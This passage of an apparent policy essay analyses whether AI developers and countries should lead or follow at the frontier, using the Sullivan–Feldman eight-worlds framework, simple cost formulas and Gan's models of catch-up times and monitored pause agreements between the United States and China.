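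Ordinary security measures may also give defenders more time than the lag alone. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. An organisation that makes it harder to get in and watches for intruders would be harder to attack than the simulated network, but how much harder is unknown because nobody was defending that network.

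## When is it better to lead, and when to follow?

Leading is worth the cost when rivals take a long time to catch up, or when each month ahead is very valuable. If others can copy a capability within a few months, it is usually cheaper to follow, as long as someone else is willing to lead. A leader can probably also slow down somewhat without losing its lead, because followers that learn from it would slow down too. How much it can slow down depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from their own work.

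### Eight worlds

In early 2026, *Foreign Affairs* published a planning framework by Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government. The essay, reprinted in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), starts from three questions.

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it level off for a long time?
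- Are breakthroughs easy or hard to copy?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or does it plan to imitate American breakthroughs and sell them cheaply?

Each question has two answers, which gives eight combinations.

| World | Superintelligence | Copying | China | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Within reach | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project |
| Two | Within reach | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and move at a measured pace |
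| Three | Within reach | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier and build up defences |
| Four | Within reach | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to strengthen defences |
| Five | Out of reach | Hard | Racing | Fund long-term research and get AI into wide use |
| Six | Out of reach | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to spread safe systems |
| Seven | Out of reach | Easy | Racing | Compete to spread American systems abroad |
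| Eight | Out of reach | Easy | Not racing | Let investment follow expected sales |

In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten chip export controls as far as the government can enforce them. If copying is easy, the value of the controls depends on why it is easy. They would be almost useless if China had good chips of its own, but could still delay China if it relied on distillation or theft. In World Seven, the controls might even make it harder to spread American systems abroad.

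The advice on secrecy depends more on how easily capabilities can be copied. If copying is hard, it is worth protecting weights, training data and data centres from theft. In World Seven, secrecy achieves little, and it may be better to publish or widely license safe versions so that other countries build on American technology.

A government should sometimes keep research spending high even when capabilities are easy to copy. Easy copying discourages private investors, who see little profit in something that rivals will soon have. But in World Three, Sullivan and Feldman would still keep research spending high, because even a short period in which only a rival had superintelligence would be dangerous.

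They advise officials to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how badly it would turn out in the worst of the others. Policy can also change the worlds. Export controls make copying harder, for example, and China has less reason to race if it expects copying to be easy.

### Leading in one thing and following in another

The framework depends on whether copying is easy or hard, which differs from one capability to the next. Rivals quickly match a leader's everyday coding ability, while only two developers lead in AI research. A company or government may therefore do best to lead in some capabilities and follow in others.

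Suppose that leading costs R and following costs cR, where c is a fraction. The leader stays ahead for L months, each worth V, and afterwards both earn the same. Leading pays if

VL > (1 − c)R

Suppose, with invented figures, that R = $100 million, c = 0.4 and V = $10 million a month. Leading then costs $60 million more than following. Each month of lead brings in $10 million, so the lead has to last more than six months to more than cover the extra cost.

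A company that led in both cases would spend an extra 120 to earn 110, so it would do better to lead only where the lead lasts seven months. However, a single large model can provide both capabilities. If one project costing 100 produced both, and following in both cost 40, leading would cost an extra 60 and earn 110. This may be one reason developers keep training general models even though rivals soon copy much of what those models can do.

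The result also depends on the cost of copying. If copying costs 65 per cent as much as the original development, the average Mansfield found for older products, the lead would have to last only 3.5 months, compared with eight months if it costs 20 per cent. Cheaper copying therefore makes leading less worthwhile, and whatever lowers the cost will often shorten the lead as well.

### What the formula leaves out

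The leader may fail. Suppose each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, and a follower spends its 40 only after another company has succeeded. The leader's expected benefit from being ahead is 5 a month. It always spends 100, while the follower spends 20 on average, so the lead has to last 16 months for the leader to recover the extra 80. If every company waits for this reason, none will develop a capability for the others to copy.

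The assumption that leader and follower earn the same afterwards is also doubtful. Customers may stay with the company they tried first, or the follower may have better products and take the market, as EMI's rivals did with the CAT scanner.

The most important omission is that a lead can grow. AI models already help to build their successors, and if each one speeds up work on the next, progress accelerates, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Suppose a developer with a four-month lead keeps a model private and uses it to do research 25 per cent faster than the follower. In a year it does what would take the follower 15 months, so its lead grows to seven months, which is long enough to be profitable by the earlier figures.

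But faster research alone does not lengthen a lead. If the follower gets equally good tools four months later and uses them equally well, its research will speed up by the same amount and it will stay four months behind. A growing lead requires an advantage that the follower does not get, such as more chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and thinks this might make the American developer's research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable.

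The measured lags have not grown at anything like that rate. Copying may have cancelled out the advantage, or AI may have started to speed up research substantially only recently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dates the start of this speedup to around the summer of 2026.

Sebastian Mallaby doubts that reaching the frontier first would settle the contest, however fast AI improves itself. In a June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, he argues that companies and armies would still need data centres to run a new model and time to agree on how to use it. This argument concerns V in the formula, because a lead could keep growing and still be worth little each month until people put the models to work.

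### Why firms lead more than suits them jointly

A company that gets ahead takes customers from its rivals, so a month's lead can be worth more to the company than to the industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that share a risk of catastrophe while competing for market leadership. In the model, going from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months if the developers race and 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interests.

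In this model, competition for customers explains more than nine-tenths of the developers' unwillingness to wait. The rest comes from impatience and the fact that each developer bears only part of the risk it creates. But Gan chose a strength of competition that would make the developers race, so the model does not prove that real companies race for this reason.

If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the developers in the model would slow to the pace that was best for them as a group. Sullivan and Feldman expect that the lack of reward for getting ahead would also drive investors away. Both effects come from setting L close to zero in the formula, and whether that is good depends on how dangerous the next AI model is.

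In the model, when only one developer slows down, its rivals also slow down, but not as much. Gan also expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

A company's business model affects how much it needs to lead. According to The Cipher Brief, the Chinese company Z.ai gets more than 60 per cent of its revenue from helping businesses deploy AI, while its compatriot MiniMax gets about 70 per cent from selling access to its models abroad. Z.ai can earn money by making an ordinary model work well for a customer, but MiniMax's customers can more easily move to a better model. These differences are also a reason not to treat China as a single player that is either racing or not.

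### The United States and China

The United States government pays for only a small part of the American lead, because private investors fund most of it. It can therefore support leading even when, by the formula, a company should follow, especially if being ahead helps with defence. But if copying became so easy that investors withdrew, the government would have to decide whether the lead was worth paying for.

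Parrack argues that the main American advantage is compute, not a few months' lead in models. He puts the compute ratio at about nine to one, so if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. By his reasoning, it could let rivals catch up on many capabilities and still get more use out of them.

Chinese developers have benefited from following. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American developers and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. Followers can use distillation, and the article suggests they might also buy the same training tasks for a tenth of the price by waiting a few months. But a follower depends on what the leader releases, and American companies have begun to withhold some of their most dangerous capabilities.

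It is hard to tell whether China has chosen to follow. On an eight-day visit in March, Mallaby found Chinese companies focused on practical uses, such as AI cameras that inspect the underside of bullet trains. But they might have the same focus if China wanted to lead and lacked the chips.

### Countries with little compute

Most countries cannot afford to lead, and many cannot afford to copy the best models either. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) says that the United States and China control 90 per cent of the world's computing power, and describes three ways for countries such as Britain, India and France to keep access to frontier AI.

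- **Ally with one power.** Britain is moving closer to the American AI industry. The risk is that the stronger partner uses access as leverage, as when the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal in December 2025 over British food standards.
- **Deal with both.** Malaysia and other South-east Asian countries seek investment from the United States and China. This works only while the two powers tolerate it.
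- **Build frontier models at home.** France says it wants to do this, but lacks the energy, compute and talent. A country that spends too little could end up with models that are expensive to develop and still not good enough to sell.

Whether a country should lead or follow depends on how much worse the second-best models are, and on whether it can remain only a year or so behind. If the capability a country needs is a commodity, being a year behind may hardly matter.

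Winter-Levy and Leicht also warn that countries cannot stockpile AI, because every request to a frontier model depends on someone else's data centre. Open-weight models are a partial exception. A government can run them on its own chips, but they become outdated. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year of a supplier cutting a country off, and the cutoff would cost the country $200 million, a fallback that prevented the whole loss would be worth up to $10 million a year. Running an open-weight model for essential services might cost less, but developing a national frontier model would cost far more.

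This kind of fallback is least reliable for defence. Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that models behind the frontier may be good enough to carry out an attack but not to stop one.

A small country can also try to become indispensable. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and the factories rely on its help year after year. South Korea, Japan and Germany are strong in robotics or precision manufacturing, which will become more valuable if good models are plentiful and putting them to use is the hard part. Data gives a country less leverage, because a buyer who has the data no longer needs the seller.

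Mallaby also recommends building on strengths like ASML, but he doubts how much they would help in a crisis. ASML did not want to follow American restrictions on sales to China, but it complied because its business is closely tied to the United States. Its machines give the Netherlands leverage over Washington only if the Dutch can withstand American pressure in return.

### Policies that work either way

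A policy is safer if it helps no matter how easy copying turns out to be, or if a government can reverse it after learning more. The table shows how some of the policies discussed so far do on both tests.

| Policy | If copying is easy | If copying is hard | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster software repairs and other defences | Needed soon | Useful, with more time to prepare | Yes |
| Getting ordinary firms to use AI well | The main source of advantage | Turns a lead into income | Yes |
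| Energy supply, skilled people and basic research | Useful for deployment | Useful for leading too | Mostly |
| Measuring how fast rivals catch up | Warns defenders | Shows how long a lead will last | Yes |
| Chip export controls | Buy some time at best | Protect the lead | A government can lift them, but cannot recall chips already sold |
| Keeping weights and methods secret | Gains little | Protects the lead | A developer can publish later, but cannot undo it |
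| A huge public programme to lead | Rivals soon share the benefits | May be worth the cost | The money is gone |

The first four are worth doing in nearly every case. Export controls and secrecy are riskier, but a government that is unsure can keep them for now and relax them later, whereas it can't undo chip sales or the publication of weights. This argument is limited because controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and lifting them would not reverse that.

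Mallaby would accept looser chip controls in exchange for a joint agreement to keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists. In June he worried that China might have a model like Mythos within a year and release it openly. Less than two months later, GLM-5.3 reached Mythos's level on one test of building exploits. He thinks American officials have concentrated on the risk of a rival government having a dangerous capability, rather than the separate risk of everyone having it.

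### Can a leader afford to slow down?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer without a lead gives up more by pausing and achieves less, since a rival will soon build the same thing. But the new policy also makes Anthropic less likely to pause as rivals get faster at copying it.

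That September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants developers to keep training models but improve them more slowly. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments.

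Amodei also insists that China must not overtake the United States. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that, by Amodei's own account, the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down. A delay of an extra year or two is much longer than the four to seven months by which followers usually trail on public benchmarks.

The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks even that would not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, which probably requires an agreement with China. He wants American developers to pause as soon as possible and negotiate, resuming only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. In the November essay Lifland was responding to, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build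 AI safely.

### Why a follower slows when the leader stops

If followers kept their present speed, a leader that stopped would lose its lead in the same number of months that it was ahead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that it would have longer. In his model,

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

where the gap is the leader's capability minus the follower's, and δ is the share of it that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so there is less to learn and the follower slows down.

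Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead and both it and the follower gain 10 points a month. The follower gets 2 of its 10 points from its own research and learns the other 8 from the leader. If the leader stops advancing, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at 10 points a month, because it learns less from the leader as the gap narrows. When the gap has halved, it learns only 4 points a month and gains 6 in total. Near the end it gains little more than its own 2.

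For a follower that was keeping pace, the formula is

catch-up time = lead × −ln(1 − s) / s

where s is the share of its progress that it was learning from the leader. The same model can also be used for a leader that slows down without stopping. At half speed, the leader in this example needs 24 months to gain 120 points instead of 12, which gives it Amodei's extra year. The table shows what happens to its lead of six months, or 60 points.

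| Share learned from the leader | Catch-up time if the leader stops | Lead left after two years at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 months | 24 points |
| 50% | 8 months | 8 points |
| None | 6 months | None; the follower overtakes after 12 months |

So the leader may be able to take an extra year if followers learn most of what they know from it, but this would still use up much of the safety margin. In the first row, a leader that had to stop completely after those two years would have about seven months before the follower caught up, down from 12.

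These figures are for a follower whose own research stays at the same speed. In Gan's full model, that research speeds up as the follower gets more chips and better AI, so a long slowdown is riskier than in the table.

### How good are the model's assumptions?

Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 12 months are an assumption rather than a finding. Gan then calculated how much the follower would have to learn from the leader to fit both figures, and got 81 per cent. If the follower learns less than that, it will catch up sooner.

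ChinaTalk's figures give a rough check. If Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without help, they could reach the level of a leader that stopped advancing in about that time on their own. This is close to Gan's 12 months, but it also depends on guesses. It uses the think tank IFP's estimate that leading American developers have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which is hard to compare with Parrack's ratios of 3.5 for a pair of developers or nine for the two countries.

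The model also treats learning as gradual, but someone who steals a leader's weights closes the gap in a day. Parrack considers the American lead an illusion as long as such theft is possible. A leader that stopped might also lose researchers to rivals still building, and the follower could move money from copying into its own research.

Recent defences against distillation offer a way to test the 81 per cent figure. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns slows it down and raises its catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. But if a follower keeps its speed while the share it learns falls to 41 per cent, its own research must be stronger than it seemed, and it would catch up in 7.6 months. If Chinese developers fall behind in 2027 because they can no longer distil American models, the United States could pause for longer without being caught. The pause would have to be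 shorter if they keep up anyway.

Even if the leader can pause without losing its lead, the pause may not make the world much safer. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if a single country develops AI at full speed, and calculates an 80 per cent chance if two countries race. If the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced AI, a 12-month pause by the leader alone to do safety research cuts the risk from 80 to 29 per cent. If the follower's AI remains dangerous after that, the pause cuts the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

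### Slowing down by other means

Parrack wants American developers to slow their research and use the spare compute for safety, security and serving customers. A developer with 3.5 times a rival's compute could match the rival's research effort with less than a third of its own compute. Parrack considers the objection that China could reduce this advantage by combining its developers' chips. If three Chinese companies with equal compute pooled their chips, the American developer would have about 1.2 times the group's compute, down from 3.5 times a single company's.

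ChinaTalk considers a different measure, in which developers keep building but wait longer to release new models. If American companies waited another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might stay about the same. The delay would give testers more time before the public could use a model. It would not help with the danger that worries Amodei most, because the developer could still use the model internally to build the next one.

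### Agreements have a clock

Two countries can pause for longer if they stop together, because neither gains on the other while both keep their word. But each has to be able to catch the other cheating in time. Gan's example assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. A follower that secretly restarted on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. If it restarted after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months, even though the visible gap had not changed.

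Inspectors who make an average of m findings a month will detect cheating within w months with a probability of

1 − e^(−mw)

As the time available shrinks, countries need more monitoring to keep the same chance of detection. Gan assigns invented values to the outcomes: 2.5 to each country if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 to a country that cheats and gets away with it. Compared with a race, cheating gains a country 2.2 if it works and nothing if the other country responds in time, while keeping the agreement gains it 1.5 for certain. A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating no better than keeping the agreement.

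Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. With Gan's costs, monitoring reaches that limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, in month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until about month 32, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, the agreement would last until about month 25.

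A government might not accept a 32 per cent chance of detection, because 68 per cent of attempts to cheat would succeed. To keep that share below 10 per cent, the countries would need six times as much monitoring from the start, which is more than three times what either would pay in the example.

The date also depends heavily on the assumed danger. If a race carried the 80 per cent risk of catastrophe that Gan calculates elsewhere, the leader would at first rather stay paused than race against a rival that cheated, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The agreement could then work only between about months 6 and 10. If a race carried a 28 per cent risk, the agreement could hardly last beyond the first day.

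So month 19 should not be taken as a forecast, but the reason for the time limit is more convincing. More chips make a secret restart faster, so an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer, though better methods could still shorten the time to respond.

Neither government seemed ready for such an agreement in September 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

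Chip controls would be a difficult part of any negotiation. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's chips so that the United States has room to slow down, while Mallaby would trade some of the restrictions for cooperation. In Gan's model, a 25 per cent cut in the speed of the follower's own research adds only 1.5 months to its catch-up time, so a small concession might do little to help the follower catch up. A large concession could help it much more, since a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for the agreement in Gan's example to start.
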